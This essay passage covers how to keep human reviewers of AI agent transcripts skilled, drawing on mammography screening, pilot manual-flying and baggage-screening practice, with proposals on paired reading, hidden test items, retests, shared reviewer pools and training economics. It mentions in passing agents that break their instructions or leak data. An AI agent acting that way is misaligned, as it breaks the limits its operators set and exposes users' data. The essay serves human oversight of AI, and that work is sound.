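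The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that reading with AI cut the number of readings by 44.2% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

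*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results, which cover cancers found between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that AI raises the rate by more than about 18%. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was the same.

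That is strong evidence for targeting expert time. But recruitment lasted only 20 months, and the radiologists had presumably learned to read without AI, so the trial can't show how well radiologists who trained on the smaller load would read.

Automation could reduce how much practice each reviewer gets. According to Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*, 95 radiologists in Norway read 247,122 examinations in 2024, with two readers for each, or about 5,200 readings per radiologist. If AI replaced one of the two readers, the average would fall to 2,600, about half the English minimum of 5,000. To keep every radiologist at 5,000, Norway would have to cut the pool to 49 people. Screen-reading takes up only 9% of these radiologists' working time, however, and they also get practice from patients with symptoms. People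 who review AI transcripts may have no second source of practice.

### Pilots and baggage screeners

Airline pilots get little practice flying by hand. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from the regional aviation safety group RASG-PA, cites data from three large airlines showing that manual flight averaged less than five minutes per flight.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has added manual manoeuvres, such as recovering from a stall, to airlines' required training. For ordinary flights, it relies on non-binding guidance. Its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises airlines to permit and encourage manual flying when conditions allow, but to avoid quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. Its *Flightpath Management* (2022) adds that airlines should identify suitable opportunities for manual flying.

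Good evidence shows that pilots need recent practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew a manual approach, and recent practice predicted their performance better than total experience did. Pilots are also poor judges of their own decline. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots believed they had kept their skills but flew all five test manoeuvres below the standard for certification. Thinking skills may fade first. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports a NASA-led study in which pilots got worse at tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display, while other skills held up fairly well.

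There is less evidence that encouragement solves the problem. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, a trade press report, finds that manual flying skills are still declining. It attributes the decline partly to restrictive airline policies and pilots' fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their mistakes.

Airport security uses a more direct method called *threat image projection*. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This gives supervisors a detection rate for each screener, which they could almost never get from real bags because so few contain weapons. But the rate only covers threats like those in the image library, and it can't prove that screeners catch more real weapons, since nobody knows how many get through.

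### Where the comparison breaks

These professions can usually find out who was right. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman had cancer, and the correct answer for an inserted picture of a gun is known in advance. But for many agent transcripts, the only reference for checking a reviewer is another expert's opinion.

Transcripts also take longer to review than mammograms. At a minute each, 5,000 mammograms take about 83 hours, enough for only 167 half-hour transcripts. But a reader finds only about 38 cancers in those 5,000 mammograms, while the evaluator's best split yields about 37 violations in 200 reviews. One expert doing all 200 would see about as many violations as an English mammogram reader sees cancers in a year, but five experts sharing them would each see about seven.

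AI agents also change much faster than tumours or weapons do. An expert who read hundreds of transcripts two years ago may never have seen how current agents break their instructions. Any yearly minimum for evaluators should therefore count only transcripts from recent systems. Any minimum would also start as a guess, as England's did, so it makes sense to follow the FAA and avoid a fixed quota for now. Evaluators could meanwhile record how much each person reads and how well they do on known cases, and eventually use those records to set a minimum.

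### Forty reviews for a trainee

Trainees in English breast screening can practise on real cases because the software records their verdicts but excludes them when it works out the result.

The invented evaluator could copy this by using 40 of her 200 reviews for paired reading, in which a trainee and an expert each read the same 20 transcripts. She draws 65 flagged and 115 unflagged transcripts for the expert, then picks 20 of these at random for the trainee, 12 flagged and 8 unflagged, without telling the expert which ones. Both people read blind and lock their verdicts before they discuss differences. Only the expert's original labels count towards the estimate.

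| Use of the 200 reviews | Expert labels | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 200 | 0.99 |
| 20 transcripts read by both | 180 | 1.04 |
| The same, with 15 minutes' discussion of each | 170 | 1.07 |
| 40 transcripts read by the trainee alone | 160 | 1.10 |

Paired reading widens the 95% margin of error only slightly, from about 1.9 points to 2.0, or to 2.1 if the discussion time is counted. If a training grant covered the trainee's time, the evaluator would lose only the discussion time.

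In return, she gets 20 direct comparisons between the trainee and an expert. About six of the transcripts will contain violations. Even if the trainee finds all six, the 95% interval for their sensitivity starts at 61%, too low to qualify anyone. A trainee who found 27 of the roughly 30 violations in five such evaluations would have an interval of 74% to 97%. A third reader could settle the disagreements, and would sometimes find that the expert was wrong.

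### Archived cases, hidden items and retests

Nobody will learn quickly from 20 transcripts at a time, so most practice has to come from old cases. An archive of these cases is especially useful for rare failures. If three in 10,000 transcripts contain a data leak, someone who reads 200 random transcripts a year will see one about every 17 years. With an archive, a trainee could read 20 in a week. Incident investigations probably provide the best cases, because investigators can use server logs to confirm what the agent did. Developers would have to allow this use of confidential transcripts, and someone would have to keep adding failures from new models.

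AI could also write practice cases. Catalini and colleagues expect such practice to shorten the time it takes to master a skill. Trainees may learn to recognise patterns typical of the model that wrote the cases, so they should also practise on real ones.

An evaluator can do the equivalent of inserting a weapon by hiding items with known answers among the ones under review. If ten of the 200 reviews go to transcripts with confirmed violations, and she leaves these out of her estimate, its standard error rises only from 0.99 to 1.01 points. One round measures a reviewer's sensitivity only roughly, since someone who catches six of the ten could have a true sensitivity from 31% to 83%. Over ten rounds, the margin of error shrinks to about ten points either way.

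The hidden items should look like the rest of the queue and include some acceptable transcripts. Otherwise, reviewers will learn to treat anything that looks planted as a violation. They should know the queue contains hidden items, but not which ones.

Reviewers also need a test before they join the pool and at intervals afterwards, because the pilots' misplaced confidence suggests that asking people whether they are still sharp won't work. A test as long as PERFORMS, with 60 transcripts at half an hour each, would take 30 hours, so two tests a year would cost about $6,660 per reviewer at Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour. Even then, someone who caught 24 of 30 violations would have a confidence interval of 63% to 90% for their detection rate, so the test could exclude people who clearly aren't ready but couldn't rank the others.

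*How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers on the PERFORMS scheme* (Chen, 2016) found that 59 newcomers detected 72% of cancers on average, while 726 experienced readers detected 86%. A pass mark set at the experienced readers' average would probably keep out many people who would improve with practice. The English programme instead advises services to pair inexperienced readers with experienced ones. The programme also separates testing from teaching. PERFORMS is deliberately hard, and its organisers discourage trainees from taking it.

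An evaluator should use poor test results to decide which reviewers need more training before using them to remove anyone. Reviewers who fear the test may avoid unfamiliar material, much as pilots avoid manual flying when they fear that flight data monitoring will flag them. The arrival of a new kind of agent is a better reason to retest reviewers than a fixed schedule.

### Rotation and shared pools

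People who only review can lose touch with the work they judge. *Flying the Needles* suggests rotating long-haul pilots onto short routes so that they land more often. In English breast screening, the people who settle disagreements between readers must also work in the clinics that examine recalled women, where they learn how doubtful cases turned out. AI reviewers could similarly spend part of the year building agents or investigating incidents, and a virologist who reviews could keep working in a laboratory.

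A single institute can't give every specialist enough review work. Suppose six institutes each need a virologist for 20 hours a year. If each hires its own, every virologist reads about 40 transcripts a year. If the institutes share two virologists, each virologist reads about 120, and the two can check whether they agree and cover each other's absences. A retainer would pay both virologists to stay available and keep up with the tests, and this would be easier to combine with another job than occasional urgent requests.

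The NHS Breast Screening Programme lets one service read images for another, but only if its own readers still get their minimum number of cases. AI institutes would need a similar rule so that one busy team doesn't get all the practice. They would also need to occasionally send the same transcripts to an outside expert, because a mistake shared by the two virologists would now affect all six institutes.

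Retired experts could enlarge the pool. The English programme allows retired readers to continue if they worked in screening for at least five years, had good results and still take part in audits.

Conflicts of interest are harder to manage in a small pool, where barring everyone who has worked for a developer might leave nobody. A workable rule would require reviewers to declare their employers and shareholdings, and bar them from giving counted verdicts on a company that has recently paid them or on its direct competitors. Reviewers with such a conflict could still teach and prepare archived cases. Whoever runs the pool should assign the items and pay reviewers the same whatever they decide.

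### Who pays when trainees earn nothing

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that employers are reluctant to pay for training in skills that workers can take to a rival. An evaluation institute that trains reviewers faces the same problem, since AI developers can offer them more money. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that junior jobs used to solve this because beginners brought in revenue while they learned. A law firm, for example, could bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts, but AI can now do much of that work.

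*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models apprenticeship as an exchange. The trainee can't pay for lessons, so she works for the expert in return, and the expert teaches slowly enough to benefit from her work. AI makes her early work worthless but may make her more productive once she is trained. Apprenticeship stays at least as profitable as before if a trained person working with AI produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times what AI produces alone.

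A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a fully trained person produces *X* a year, and a trainee can leave at any time to earn whatever her current skill is worth. She will work unpaid only while the promise of further training is worth more to her than leaving. If she discounts future income at a rate *d*, the expert can let her output reach at most *X* × e^(−*d* × years of training left). Over *T* years of training, the expert's gain in today's money is:

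expert's gain = *X* × *T* × e^(−*dT*)

Longer training means more years of unpaid work, but the trainee has to start at a lower level of skill. The gain is largest when *T* is 1/*d*, and the trainee then starts at *X*/*e*, or 37% of an expert's output. AI does no harm as long as it can do less than that. If it can do more, the trainee has to start at a higher level, which leaves the expert less to teach in exchange for work. With an invented discount rate of 10%, and no change in what experts produce, the results are:

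| AI's output alone, as a share of an expert's | Length of training | Expert's gain compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 37% or less | 10 years | 100% |
| 50% | 6.9 years | 94% |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 49% |
| 90% | 1.1 years | 26% |

This bargain probably suits review work badly. A trainee's labels can't help validate an automated judge until she is nearly as reliable as an expert, and the judge can do the easy sorting for a cent per item. In the paired scheme above, her labels add no value.

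In *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Abraham Kim discusses some remedies with Rayo. Trainees could accept lower pay for some years after they qualify, governments could subsidise training with grants or loans, or universities could teach more before trainees start work. The lower pay would be hard to enforce if a developer offered a reviewer twice as much. University courses could teach statistics and general principles, but not how current agents fail. Joint funding of training seems to suit evaluators best, because every institute and developer that uses the pool benefits, whoever trained the reviewers.

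Employers could also redesign junior jobs around checking AI. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches a path for call-centre staff from answering calls to handling escalated cases and then to evaluating quality, but leaves open whether firms would pay for this. Keeping up the number of junior jobs may not be enough. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that technology can reduce the expertise passed on just by changing which experts beginners learn from. A shared pool should therefore reserve some of its best reviewers' time for trainees.

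### Would better judges make the pool unnecessary?

For some tasks, automated judges could plausibly become so good that training reviewers would waste money, especially where a test run or a proof checker can confirm the answer. A judge that repeatedly passes validation on similar material also needs fewer checks, so the reviewer pool could shrink over time.

Experts are still needed to check that an automated judge is good enough. To show with 95% confidence that a judge catches at least 95% of violations, they would need to find 59 violations and confirm that the judge caught them all. At a violation rate of 5.9%, that means reading about 1,000 random transcripts, or 500 hours of work, for one kind of system. The experts would also have to be reliable enough to recognise violations that the judge missed.

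This justifies keeping a small pool of reviewers in every field, but not necessarily a large one. If a field stopped training reviewers and later found a fault in its automated judges, rebuilding the pool could take years. Even the MASAI trial, the best evidence yet for using fewer expert readings, required qualified radiologists, nearly 106,000 women and two years of follow-up.
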